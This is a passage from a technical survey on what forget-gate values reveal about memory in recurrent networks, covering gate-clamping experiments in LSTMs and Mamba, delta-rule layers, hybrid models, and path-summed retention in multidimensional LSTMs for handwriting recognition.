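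Replacing "the boy" with "the boys" and keeping "near the cars" the same would test the units while they are supposed to hold their value. If the account by Lakretz and colleagues is right, the difference should last until the verb, however many words come before it. Chien and colleagues cut sentences at the fifteenth word, regardless of the grammar. The resulting timescales correlated at 0.83 with the original ones, but a correlation across hundreds of units is weak evidence about any two of them. The output gates may shorten the measured timescale further, since they hide part of the stored value until just before the verb.

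The average forget gate would have much the same weakness as the swap, because the sentence determines how long a number unit has to retain information.

### Clamping and replacing gate values

An ablated unit can't store, hold or pass on anything, so ablation doesn't show which of these functions the network needed. Clamping a gate can be more specific. For example, forcing the forget gate of unit 988 to 0 at the word "near" would erase the stored grammatical number but leave the unit able to store and output new content. If agreement then failed, the network must have relied on the value that the cell carried past that word. Lakretz and colleagues disabled whole units and did not try this.

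Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, ran a comparable test on Falcon Mamba, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a Mamba model has many channels, each with its own small memory. At every token, the model multiplies the old values in that memory by decay factors between 0 and 1, which act as forget gates. Airlangga and colleagues gave the model a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then had it complete one of them. They multiplied each channel's decay factors together over the whole list to get its retention weights. They then selected the channels in which more than 70% of the stored values would keep at least 70% of their size.

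They then set the decay factors of these channels to 0 at the first statement, in the three layers that had the most of them. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect, so the intervention alone did not cause the drop. This directly supports reading gates, because the gate values alone identified channels that the model needed for its earliest information. The result applies to the channels as a group, however, and some of them may have held nothing useful. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a similar concentration in other state space models, where removing the 5 to 10% of channels most involved in recall did more damage than removing random ones.

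Clamping a gate can give it a value it would never have in that situation, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar conditions. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, reduced this problem by taking the replacement values from the same model on almost the same text. They tested whether two Mamba-2 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, could find one person's number in a long phonebook. The models were given the person's name before the phonebook, so in principle they only had to remember one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook got longer. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

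Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the right number while the model read the version with the extra word, then inserted them while it read the version without that word. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of the version with the word. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy to the level of the version without it. They could also make accuracy nearly perfect or nearly zero by multiplying the gates at those ten digits by a constant.

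In Mamba-2, a larger gate value both makes the old state fade faster and writes the current token more strongly. Raising the gates at the ten digits therefore stored the number more strongly, while the model computed its gates at all other tokens as usual. So the model can fail to recall a distant number because it wrote the number too weakly, even if its gates keep what it stored from fading over the rest of the phonebook.

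## Networks whose gates depend only on the input

Much of the difficulty in reading an LSTM's gates comes from the connection that feeds the previous hidden state back into the gates and the candidate. Many recurrent layers in current language models lack this connection, mainly for speed, and compute their gates from the current input alone. Without it, a computer can calculate all the gates for a text at once and combine the steps in parallel. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) converts the LSTM by dropping the previous hidden state from its gates and candidate and removing the tanh. The result, minLSTM, has no output gate and scales its forget and input gates to sum to 1, as *Minimal Convolutional RNNs Accelerate Spatiotemporal Learning* (2025) describes.

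Mamba and gated linear attention belong to the same family. *Muir* (2026) distinguishes them from designs such as RetNet, whose memory fades at fixed rates regardless of the input.

The xLSTM belongs only partly to this family. *xLSTM* (2024) introduces two kinds of block. The sLSTM keeps the hidden-state feedback, although only within groups of cells called heads, while the mLSTM drops the feedback so that it can run in parallel. Models built from these blocks therefore differ in whether they have the feedback. *xLSTM-Mixer* (2024), a forecasting model, uses only sLSTM blocks, whereas *xLSTM-SENet* (2025), which removes noise from speech, uses the mLSTM as its main block. The gates of an sLSTM call for the same caution in interpretation as those of an ordinary LSTM.

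### The exact weight of an input

In the simplest case, a layer holds one number $h_t$ and updates it like this:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

The gate $a_t$, the write strength $b_t$ and the readout strength $c_t$ all depend on the current input. Substituting the update into itself, starting from an empty memory, gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} c_t \,(a_{s+1} \cdots a_t)\, b_s \, x_s$$

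The weight of input $s$ in output $t$ is the readout at $t$, times the gates in between, times the write at $s$. The LSTM's cell state has a similar formula, but there a change at step $s$ can also change the later gates and candidates. If two inputs to this layer differ only at step $s$, all later gates and writes are the same, so

$$h_t - h'_t = a_{s+1} \cdots a_t \,(h_s - h'_s)$$

This holds for differences of any size, whereas a derivative describes only small ones. A latch, which keeps a bit through hidden-state feedback while its forget gate is closed, is impossible in such a layer. If the gates multiply to 0.001, a thousandth of the difference is left and nothing in the layer can restore it. (Mamba first blends each token with the few before it, so changing one token also changes the gates at the next few steps.)

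Here is a three-step example with gates $a_2 = 0.9$ and $a_3 = 0.5$ and a readout of $c_3 = 2$:

| Step | Input | Write | Gates up to step 3 | Weight in $y_3$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 2 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | none | 2 × 0.5 = 1.00 | −1.00 |

The contributions add up to −0.23. Running the update step by step gives the same result, because the memory goes from 0.8 to 0.77 to −0.115, and the readout doubles the last value. The layer retains a slightly larger fraction of the second input than of the first (0.5 compared with 0.45), but the second input has only about a seventh of the first input's weight because the layer wrote it weakly.

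The mLSTM block divides what it reads by a running total of its input gates, so its output also depends on that total. The input gate is exponential and has no upper limit. Suppose the block writes one value with an input gate of 1 and then another under the same key with an input gate of 20, while the forget gate stays at 1. The first value hasn't decayed, but it now has a weight of only 1/21.

### Mamba as hidden attention

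*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) arranges these weights in a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. An attention layer in a transformer produces the same kind of table, but Mamba produces far more of them. A small vision model based on Mamba has 384 channels, compared with 3 attention heads in a similar transformer, and each channel has a table for each of its several state values. Adding up a channel's tables gives the exact weights, but entries with opposite signs can cancel. If a second state value gave the first input in the example a weight of −0.72, the channel would store that input in both state values, but the input's total weight in the output would be zero.

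Ali and colleagues compared the tables of a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model with the attention of Pythia-160m, a transformer of similar size. In both models, links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. But the comparison covered only the first 64 tokens of each text, so it is weak evidence about long-range memory.

They also tested the tables on image classifiers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. For each image, they averaged the tables over channels, accounted for the connections that carry a layer's input past it, and multiplied the results across layers to get one map of relevance. Then they blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of relevance. Average accuracy was 18.8% when the most relevant pixels went first and 41.9% when the least relevant went first, so the maps identify pixels that the classifier uses. When they averaged the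 tables across layers instead of multiplying them, the gap narrowed from 23 to 17 points. The weights within each layer are exact either way, but how useful the map is depends on how one combines the layers.

*DeciMamba* (2024) uses the hidden attention to measure how far back each output reaches on average. By this measure, Mamba's reach is limited on texts longer than those it was trained on. Averages can hide a few channels with long memory, and *LongMamba* (2025) examines the weights channel by channel instead.

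### Strong retention without good recall

A model can have high gate products and still fail to find what it has stored. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the first token Mamba-2 models keep. In these models, all the channels of a head share one gate. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token after about 8,000 tokens, the length of the training texts. All but the smallest model found a five-digit passkey with almost perfect accuracy in texts of up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even when the passkey was very near the end of the text. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had kept so much that the stored items interfered with each other.

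They tested this by making the models forget old content, which they could remove exactly because the state is a weighted sum. They subtracted the state from $r$ steps ago, multiplied by all the gates since, which is what remains of everything up to that point. This wouldn't work in an LSTM, because the old content has also influenced what the cell wrote later. The subtraction reduced the loss on long texts without any retraining. Multiplying every gate by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75 also helped, but made predictions on short texts worse. Over 8,000 steps, the factor of 0.9999 alone more than halves what remains of the old content.

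Theory suggests a similar trade-off. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) shows for a simplified model that, without decay, a relevant item competes with every other item in the context. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) argues that memories in such layers either fade exponentially or blur together. It proposes fixing the gate of one state value at 1 and that of another at 0, so that the layer always has both a long memory and a clear record of the current token.

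### Effective state-size

The weight formula also clarifies the effective state-size that Parnichkun and colleagues compute from the effects of past inputs on future outputs. With one state value, each effect is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on the past and one that depends only on the future. The table of effects therefore has rank 1, however slowly or quickly the memory fades. With $N$ state values, the rank is at most $N$. Most of their experiments used a softer count based on entropy, in which two equally strong directions count as 2, but two directions count as about 1.06 if one is a hundredth as strong as the other. The measure therefore estimates how many separate pieces of information from the past affect the outputs.

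To test it, they trained small models to read a list of key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. They compared standard attention with three recurrent layers: linear attention, which has no gate and so always multiplies its old state by 1; a version with fixed gates; and gated linear attention, whose gates depend on the input. Across models and tasks, effective state-size per pair correlated with accuracy more strongly than available state size per pair did. Some models failed because they had only 8 state values and used nearly all of them. With 128 pairs, the two gated layers could fail even with a large state because they left much of it unused, a problem the ungated layer did not have.

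Parnichkun and colleagues compared the layer types on ordinary text by training a billion-parameter language model with each and measuring effective state-size at tokens that separate one passage from the next. It dropped most clearly with standard attention, less with gated linear attention, very little with fixed gates and not noticeably without gates. Recall of word pairs from earlier in the text followed nearly the same order. Four models are too few to establish that better resetting causes better recall. But the model with the ungated layer was the worst at recall, even though that layer has a retention weight of 1 at every distance, which is higher than is possible with any decaying gate.

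Training may be part of the explanation. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that, when models are trained directly on recall, the number of associations they can retrieve grows roughly in proportion to the size of their state. Standard language model training did not reliably produce this ability.

### The delta rule

Linear attention stores each value under a key, a list of numbers that works like an address, and a later query retrieves what is stored under similar keys. A decay gate fades many associations together. As *Muir* points out, it can't erase one of them and leave the others in the same channel intact. Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced, can do so by means of a *delta rule*. Its update, which *FG²-GDN* (2026) writes as a single formula, changes a table of numbers $S$ in two steps:

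$$M = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = M + \beta_t\, k_t\,(v_t - M^\top k_t)^\top$$

Here $k_t$ is the key, $v_t$ the value, $\alpha_t$ the decay gate and $\beta_t$ the write strength, between 0 and 1. The first step decays the whole table to $M$, and $M^\top k_t$ in the second step is the decayed table's output for the current key. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) describes the update as first correcting what the memory returns for that key and then writing the new value there.

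Suppose the layer stores the type of a bracket under the key (1, 0), and the decay gate stays at 1 from then on. A single later write can have very different effects, depending on its key and strength:

| Key of the later write | Write strength | Old value left, judged by the gate | Old value actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 100% | 64% |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
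| (1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows how much of the old value a query for (1, 0) still retrieves. For keys of length 1, it is $1 - \beta(k \cdot k')^2$, where $k$ and $k'$ are the old and new keys. After many writes, the weight of value $s$ in output $t$ for a query $q_t$ is

$$\beta_s\; q_t^\top \big[A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\big]\, k_s, \qquad A_u = \alpha_u\,(I - \beta_u k_u k_u^\top)$$

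Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged. The formula is still exact within the layer, but calculating it requires the keys and write strengths as well as the gates.

Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, note that in Alibaba's Qwen models the erasing can only remove content, so the gate product is an upper bound on what survives. A low product therefore rules out retention in that head, but a high product doesn't establish it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashQLA*, recorded the gates of two Qwen3.8 models on texts of 32,000 tokens. The gates alone reduced old content to less than 0.005% within 8,000 tokens in 66.9% of heads in the 27-billion-parameter model and 80.7% in the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. At a constant gate, that is a timescale of at most about 800 tokens. Those heads can't hold information from much further back, but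 the others might. Each head's exact window varied with the text.

*STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the erasing matters. In one experiment, they introduced a single rounding error into the memory of 32 heads of the 27-billion-parameter model and ran 7,936 more updates. The error's squared effect on the outputs was 19 to 27 times as large when they stopped the delta rule from correcting it, depending on the precision of the rounding. Across all 2,304 heads, however, the half-life calculated from the gates had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the total error that built up in the memory when they rounded it at every step. In this model, gates seem fairly good at ranking heads by memory length but can greatly overstate how much survives. The evidence is indirect because a rounding error can point in any direction, whereas a stored value lies along its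 key and is fully exposed to later writes under the same key.

Newer versions weaken the bound itself. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) has separate erase and write gates for each channel. Suppose the memory holds (1, −1), the key is (0.71, 0.71), the decay gate is 1, and the erase gate is open only for the first component. If the layer writes nothing new, the update given in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) changes the memory to (0.5, −1.5), which is 12% larger than before even though the decay gate never exceeds 1. *Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex numbers for its state transitions, which can rotate a stored value as well as shrink it, so whether the readout recovers that value also depends on the rotation.

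### Readout, redundancy and depth

Many current models combine recurrent layers with attention. In Qwen3.5, one layer in four uses attention, so a distant word can affect the output without passing through any recurrent memory. This makes it harder to tell what a high gate product contributes to the output.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two routes separately in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and another hybrid, Falcon-H1-3B, a text such as a small dictionary or an instruction to answer only in French. Before asking a question, they deleted either the attention layers' record of that text or the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, the models never retrieved a dictionary entry, even from very short dictionaries, but they followed the language instruction 70 to 80% as well as the intact models.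 With only the attention record, the models could look up entries but almost never answered in the requested language.

Deleting one route puts the model in an unfamiliar condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention record of one text with the recurrent state of another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took the dictionary entry from the first text and the language from the second. The recurrent state clearly affects the output in these models, but mainly the style of the answer. The experiment could not rule out that the recurrent state also contains the dictionary entries in some form the model doesn't read. Consistent with these results, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that hybrids need attention to recall input from more than a few hundred tokens back.

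Mia and Amini doubled the decay rate of every recurrent head in three Qwen3.5 models, which squares each gate. A constant gate of 0.99 becomes about 0.98, which halves its half-life. On a development set of mathematics problems, the models then wrote 12 to 23% less reasoning before answering, without a detectable loss of accuracy. Slowing the decay lengthened the reasoning by up to 61% and reduced accuracy in 17 of 18 settings. The gates therefore influence behavior, but because each change affected every head at once, the experiment doesn't identify which stored information made the difference.

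Stacking layers limits the use of the exact formula, even in a model without attention. Only the lowest layer computes its gates from single tokens or short groups of them. Each higher layer receives the output of the layer below, which reflects earlier text, so changing one token can change all later gates in the higher layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concludes that layers in hybrid models also divide up retrieval, with the linear-attention layers building the query that attention uses to search the text. A recurrent layer can therefore be essential for recalling a distant word even if it never stored that word.

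## Why two-dimensional recurrence changes what a forget gate means

A sequence has only one route from step $k$ to step $t$ through the cell state, so the retention weight is a single product of forget gates. When an LSTM scans an image in two dimensions, many routes connect one point to another, and the retention weight is the sum of the products along all of them. A gate value that would cause rapid forgetting in text can therefore produce stable or even exploding memory in an image.

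### One forget gate per dimension

Graves, Fernández and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Multi-Dimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended recurrent networks from sequences to grids such as images. The network processes each point of an image after the points directly to the left of and above it. At each point, it combines the local pixel values with the hidden states from those two neighbors. One such layer only receives information from above and to the left, so Graves and colleagues used four layers, each starting from a different corner, and connected them all to the output.

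In their multidimensional LSTM, or MDLSTM, each cell has one forget gate per dimension. In two dimensions, the update that Leifert and colleagues write out is

$$c_{x,y} = f^{\rightarrow}_{x,y}\, c_{x-1,y} + f^{\downarrow}_{x,y}\, c_{x,y-1} + i_{x,y}\, g_{x,y}$$

$$h_{x,y} = o_{x,y} \tanh(c_{x,y})$$

The gate $f^{\rightarrow}$ multiplies the cell state from the left, and $f^{\downarrow}$ multiplies the one from above. Each gate lies between 0 and 1, but their sum can be anything up to 2. If both neighboring cell states are 0.8 and both gates are 0.9, the new cell state is 1.44 even if the cell writes nothing. In a one-dimensional LSTM, the cell state can grow only when the cell writes.

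MDLSTMs still worked well in practice. According to Leifert and colleagues, a network built from them did best in three document analysis competitions in 2009.

### Counting the paths

Suppose a cell stores a value at one point, and we want to know how much of it remains at the point one step right and one step down. The value can go right then down, or down then right. Each path contributes the product of its two forget gates, and the cell adds the contributions. With all gates at 0.9, the retention weight is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62.

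For any two points $p$ and $q$, the retention weight is

$$W(p,q) = \sum_{\text{paths from } p \text{ to } q} \;\; \prod_{\text{steps of the path}} f$$

As in one dimension, this covers only memory that travels through the cell state and neglects the detour through the hidden state. If $q$ lies $\Delta_x$ steps to the right of $p$ and $\Delta_y$ steps below it, the number of paths is

$$\frac{(\Delta_x + \Delta_y)!}{\Delta_x!\;\Delta_y!}$$

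With more dimensions, the number of paths is the factorial of the total number of steps, divided by the factorial of the number of steps along each dimension. In one dimension, there is only one path.

For 10 steps right and 10 steps down, there are 184,756 paths, each with 20 gates. If both forget gates have the same constant value everywhere, the retention weight is the number of paths times that value to the power of 20:

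| Value of both forget gates | Weight 20 steps along one axis | Weight 10 steps right and 10 down | Total over all points 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00000001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 6.8 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 22,000 | 127,000 |

With both forget gates at 0.5, only a millionth of a value remains after 20 steps along a row, but 18% reaches a point 10 steps across and 10 steps down. With both at 0.9, the value still fades along the row but explodes along the diagonal.

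The last column depends on the sum of the two gates, because each step multiplies the total over all points at a given distance by that sum. The total shrinks if the sum is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1. The ratio of the gates determines how the total spreads out. For example, gates of 0.9 to the right and 0.1 downward also sum to 1, but 12% of a value then remains 20 steps to the right, while less than a hundred-thousandth reaches the point 10 steps right and 10 down.

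A single cell can therefore have memory that grows in some directions and fades in others. With both gates at 0.6, the weight grows over long distances only in directions where horizontal and vertical steps each make up at least about 21% of the total. Closer to the horizontal or vertical, there are too few paths to make up for the loss at each step.

Small differences in gate values also matter much more than they do in a sequence. For $k$ steps in each of two dimensions, with both gates at $f$, the approximation that Leifert and colleagues use becomes

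$$W \approx \frac{(2f)^{2k}}{\sqrt{\pi k}}$$

For 100 steps right and 100 steps down, this gives a weight of about 0.001 at $f = 0.49$ and about 3 at $f = 0.51$. In a sequence, nothing measurable would survive 200 steps at either value. Initial settings that suit sequences can also be unsuitable for images. With the common default bias of 1, which puts both forget gates at 0.73, the weight 10 steps right and 10 down is about 350.

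### Resets and averages in two dimensions

In a sequence, a forget gate that closes for one step erases everything the cell held before. In an image, closing both forget gates at one point blocks only the paths that pass through it. Closing them at the midpoint of the example, 5 steps right and 5 down, blocks 63,504 of the 184,756 paths. With all other gates at 0.6, the retention weight falls from 6.8 to 4.4, so the value still arrives larger than it started. To erase it completely, the cell would have to close its gates at every point along a barrier, such as the 11 points in the rectangle that are 10 steps from the start.

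Average gate activations are also less informative in two dimensions than in a sequence. Suppose the gate for the left neighbor is 1 and the gate for the upper neighbor is 0 at half of the points, chosen at random, and the reverse holds at the other half. Each gate averages 0.5, as in the second row of the table. But each cell copies one neighbor exactly, so a value can cross the image along a winding path without fading. In a sequence, a gate that was closed half the time would leave the cell with almost no long memory.

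The retention weight is still easy to calculate, because a computer doesn't have to list the paths. It can place a 1 at the starting point, switch off all writing and apply the update across the grid. The resulting value at each point is the retention weight there. This calculation requires the gates at every point of the rectangle, which means 220 relevant values in the example, compared with 20 for a sequence. Saturation plots and average gate values do not contain this information.

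### Three properties of a good memory cell

Leifert and colleagues define three properties that they think a cell needs to work as a stable memory. They use the truncated gradient, so the properties concern the cell state alone:

- **The cell can preserve an input.** Suitable gate values keep it almost intact up to any later point and keep out nearly everything else.
- **Old content can't grow.** Whatever the gates do, the derivative of a later cell state with respect to an earlier one stays between 0 and 1.
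- **The output gate always works.** Whatever the cell holds, one setting of the gates lets changes in the cell state through to the output with at least some fixed strength, and another keeps them below a lower fixed strength.

The MDLSTM has the first property. To preserve an input throughout a rectangle, the proof sets both forget gates close to 0.5 at every interior point. Along the top and left edges, where the input can arrive from only one neighbor, it sets the gate for that neighbor close to 1 and the other close to 0. Each interior cell then takes half of the value from the left and half from above, so nearly the full value reaches every cell. Under the one-dimensional formula, a gate of 0.5 would have a timescale of only 1.4 steps. If the gates along the edges were also 0.5, only 18% of the value would remain 10 steps right and 10 down, so the gates near that endpoint alone would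 not distinguish the two cases.

The MDLSTM lacks the second property. Leifert and colleagues prove that its gradient can explode in two or more dimensions, because the number of paths grows exponentially with distance and the gates may not be small enough to compensate. They also point out that forget gates start near 0.5 if their initial weights are small. This is the borderline value in two dimensions, but in three dimensions it makes the gradient explode from the start of training. There are 756,756 paths between points 5 steps apart in each of three dimensions, and with gates at 0.5 the retention weight is 23.

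Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves (2015), in *Grid Long Short-Term Memory*, describe the same problem and solve it by giving each dimension its own memory. The horizontal memory then runs only along rows and the vertical one only along columns, so each has a single path and the ordinary product of forget gates applies again. But information can move diagonally only by leaving one memory and entering the other through the hidden state, and the product does not cover this step. (Gates below 1 do not always prevent growth in one dimension either. *KDA+* (2026) constructs a layer with matrix updates whose state keeps growing after writing stops, although the decay gate is always 0.99.)

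### How a large cell state hides its contents

When a cell state explodes, old content becomes stronger with distance, but very little of that information reaches the rest of the network, because $\tanh(c)$ is close to 1 or −1 for any large cell state. If the cell holds 10 after one input and 12 after another, the two outputs differ by less than a hundred-millionth. Leifert and colleagues conclude that such a cell's output is roughly plus or minus the value of its output gate, so the cell works like an ordinary unit without memory. With peephole connections, a large cell state also forces the output gate to 0 or 1, which leaves only −1, 0 and 1 as possible outputs.

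The sign of the cell state still gets through and could carry one bit, but the cell can't easily change it. With both forget gates at 0.9, a write of 0.01 grows to about 225 over 10 steps right and 10 down, while a single new write adds at most 1.

This is also why the one-dimensional LSTM lacks the third property. If a cell keeps writing positive values with its forget gate near 1, its state grows steadily until it reaches the flat part of the tanh, and opening the output gate no longer helps. In two dimensions the state can grow exponentially, which leaves far fewer steps in which to correct it.

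The problem occurs in practice. Maillette de Buy Wenniger, Schomaker and Way (2019), in *No Padding Please*, built MDLSTM networks for handwriting and found that cell states grew rapidly and could become infinite. Limiting gradient size during training did not fix this.

### Averaging the old states

The simplest remedy is to halve both forget gates so that their sum can't exceed 1. Leifert and colleagues tried this and found that the gradient then vanished quickly along some paths. With halved gates, a value moving straight along a row loses at least half its size at every step, even when the gates are fully open. They also tried connecting the squared cell states to the forget gates, so that the cell could learn to close them in time, and adding a penalty for large cell states to the training objective. Neither change worked, so they redesigned the cell.

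Their *Stable* cell first combines the two old states into a weighted average and then treats the result like the single old state of a one-dimensional LSTM. In two dimensions, one additional gate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is enough:

$$\bar c_{x,y} = \lambda_{x,y}\, c_{x-1,y} + (1-\lambda_{x,y})\, c_{x,y-1}$$

$$c_{x,y} = f_{x,y}\, \bar c_{x,y} + i_{x,y}\, g_{x,y}$$

An average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so old content can't grow. The cell can still preserve a value almost unchanged, for example along a row where $\lambda$ and $f$ are near 1. *Parallel Sequence Modeling via Generalized Spatial Propagation Network* (2025) proves that a newer linear recurrence is stable if, as here, its weights on the old states sum to 1.

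In a Stable cell, the forget gate regains part of its one-dimensional meaning. The retention weight can't exceed the largest product of forget gates along any single path, so low forget gates everywhere rule out long retention through the cell state. High forget gates don't guarantee it, because $\lambda$ determines where the value goes. If $f$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5 everywhere, the weights are the same as in an MDLSTM with both gates at 0.5, and about a millionth of the value remains after 20 steps along a row.

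The state of a Stable cell can still grow steadily if the cell keeps writing values of the same sign. The *Leaky* cell prevents this by replacing the input gate with $1-f$, as in a leaky unit:

$$c_{x,y} = f_{x,y}\, \bar c_{x,y} + (1-f_{x,y})\, g_{x,y}$$

The cell state is now an average of old and new content, and since $g$ lies between −1 and 1, so does the state. The slope of the tanh is at least 0.42 in this range, so the output gate always works. The *LeakyLP* cell also has a second output gate, which lets it output a mixture of the new state and the averaged old one:

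$$h_{x,y} = \tanh\big(o^{(0)}_{x,y}\, c_{x,y} + o^{(1)}_{x,y}\, \bar c_{x,y}\big)$$

| Cell | Can preserve an input | Old content can't grow | Output gate always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional LSTM | yes | yes | no |
| MDLSTM | yes | no | no |
| Stable | yes | yes | no |
| Leaky and LeakyLP | yes | yes | yes |

"LP" stands for lowpass, a filter that lets slow changes through and suppresses fast ones. Leifert and colleagues derived this cell from filter theory, right after conceding that the use of long-term dependencies in multilayer networks is hard to measure. They suggested viewing a cell as a feature extractor instead. Higher layers work at a lower resolution, so a useful cell should produce output that varies more slowly than its input. The second output gate is therefore meant to smooth the output, not to extend the cell's memory.

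### The handwriting experiment

To compare the cells, Leifert and colleagues trained networks to transcribe handwritten Arabic names of Tunisian towns and villages. Each network had three two-dimensional layers, with the image shrinking from one to the next. They trained ten networks of each type from different random starting weights on 30,000 images and recorded each network's lowest label error rate, a measure like the character error rate, on 2,493 other images. They then repeated the comparison on French words, with about 44,000 training images:

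| Cells, from lowest to highest layer | Arabic, best network | Arabic, median | Arabic, worst network | French, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLSTM, MDLSTM, MDLSTM | 8.58% | 10.58% | 14.73% | 16.50% |
| Stable, MDLSTM, MDLSTM | 8.78% | 9.55% | 11.75% | 15.11% |
| Leaky, MDLSTM, MDLSTM | 8.87% | 9.10% | 10.47% | 15.85% |
| LeakyLP, MDLSTM, MDLSTM | 8.24% | 8.93% | 9.40% | 15.30% |
| LeakyLP, LeakyLP, MDLSTM | 8.35% | 8.91% | 11.27% | 14.92% |
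| LeakyLP, LeakyLP, LeakyLP | 8.92% | 9.74% | 11.69% | 15.52% |

They expected the lowest layer to matter most because it processes the image at the highest resolution, which gives its cells more steps in which to saturate. It also has few cells, so each saturated one does more damage. On the Arabic names, replacing the MDLSTM cells in that layer with LeakyLP cells reduced the median error from 10.58% to 8.93%. With LeakyLP cells in all three layers, the error was 9.74%.

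This last result partly reflects the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights. Leifert and colleagues used the same low rate for all the networks in the table but suspected that LeakyLP cells needed a higher one, because smaller gradients pass through them. At five times the rate, the median for networks with LeakyLP in all three layers was 8.78%, while the median for pure MDLSTM networks rose to 11.44%. On the French words, the higher rate reduced the median to 12.87% for networks with LeakyLP in the lower two layers. The worst of those networks (13.42%) did better than the best pure MDLSTM network at any learning rate tested (14.41%).

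The new cells clearly improved transcription, but this doesn't show that the networks used long-range context. Leifert and colleagues explain the Arabic results by saying that, when MDLSTM cells don't saturate, they perform about as well as LeakyLP cells. The error rates fit this well, since the best MDLSTM network came close to the best LeakyLP network (8.58% compared with 8.24%), while the worst ones were much further apart (14.73% compared with 9.40%). When a cell saturates, its output no longer reflects what it holds, including what it has just read from the neighboring points. Preventing saturation could therefore improve accuracy even if the network never used anything more than a few pixels away.

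Other explanations are possible. LeakyLP cells tolerate a wider range of learning rates, so they may be easier to train. Their smoothing could also help with noisy strokes, which is a local effect. The ranking of the cells doesn't show which explanation is right, since the Stable cell did best in the lowest layer on French words but worst of the three new cells on Arabic names. Testing for long-range use would require changing a distant part of the image and measuring the effect on the transcription, which Leifert and colleagues did not do.

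### A recent treatment of the path problem

The problem returned when researchers extended newer recurrent layers, whose gates depend only on the input, from sequences to images. *pLSTM* (Pöppel, Freinschlag and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a layer for grids and other networks of points without loops. Because the gates don't depend on the hidden state, the sum over paths gives the exact influence of one point on another within the layer.

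In Pöppel and colleagues' pLSTM, the cell states belong to the connections between neighboring points instead of the points. A value that arrives at a point from the left can continue to the right or turn downward, and a value from above can continue downward or turn right. Each of these four transitions has its own gate, so the network can control the paths directly.

In *P-mode*, for propagation, all four transitions are possible, but the gates that distribute an arriving value can sum to at most 1. If a share $\alpha$ always goes right and the rest goes down, the value travels roughly along a line whose direction depends on $\alpha$. The total stays constant, as with both MDLSTM gates at 0.5, but it spreads out sideways. After $\Delta$ steps, the largest retention weight is about

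$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 0.18 after 20 steps and 0.06 after 200. So the memory at each point fades even when the total is preserved, though much more slowly than the exponential decay under a constant gate in a sequence. Pöppel and colleagues note that some other image models use a fixed factor of ½, so they can carry information over long distances only along the diagonal.

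In *D-mode*, for distribution, only one of the two turns is possible anywhere in the layer. If values can turn from right to down but never from down to right, the only way to reach a point 10 steps right and 10 down is to go all the way right first. With only one path to each point, all gates can be at 1 without causing an explosion, and a value can reach every point below and to the right at full strength. The product of gates along that path is the retention weight, as in a sequence. However, the layer loses the directionality that P-mode provides.

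Pöppel and colleagues tested pLSTM on images that contain an arrow and a circle at random positions. The network has to decide whether the arrow points at the circle, so it has to combine information from two places. This makes success better evidence of long-range use than a low error rate on handwriting, although the two objects can sometimes be close together. They trained on images of 192 × 192 pixels and also tested on images twice as wide and high:

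| Model | Accuracy, same size | Accuracy, larger images |
|---|---|---|
| pLSTM, alternating P-mode and D-mode | 97.2% | 77.8% |
| P-mode only | 97.8% | 74.6% |
| D-mode only | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| Gates that do not depend on the image | 97.5% | 78.4% |
| Vision transformer | 91.5% | 70.7% |

D-mode alone did best on the larger images, even though the task is about direction. The network may recover the direction from other information, such as which of the four scans a value came from. The version with fixed gates, which have the same values whether or not the arrow points at the circle, did as well as the full model, so the network did not need its gates to select which parts of an image to remember.

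## How stacked layers obscure where long-range context is carried

In a single two-dimensional layer, the gates determine the retention weight between any two points, even when many paths connect them. But Leifert and colleagues stacked three such layers in their handwriting networks. In a stack, distant input can reach the output partly through one layer's memory and partly through another's.

### Short memories add up

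The simplest case is a unit that averages its input over time:

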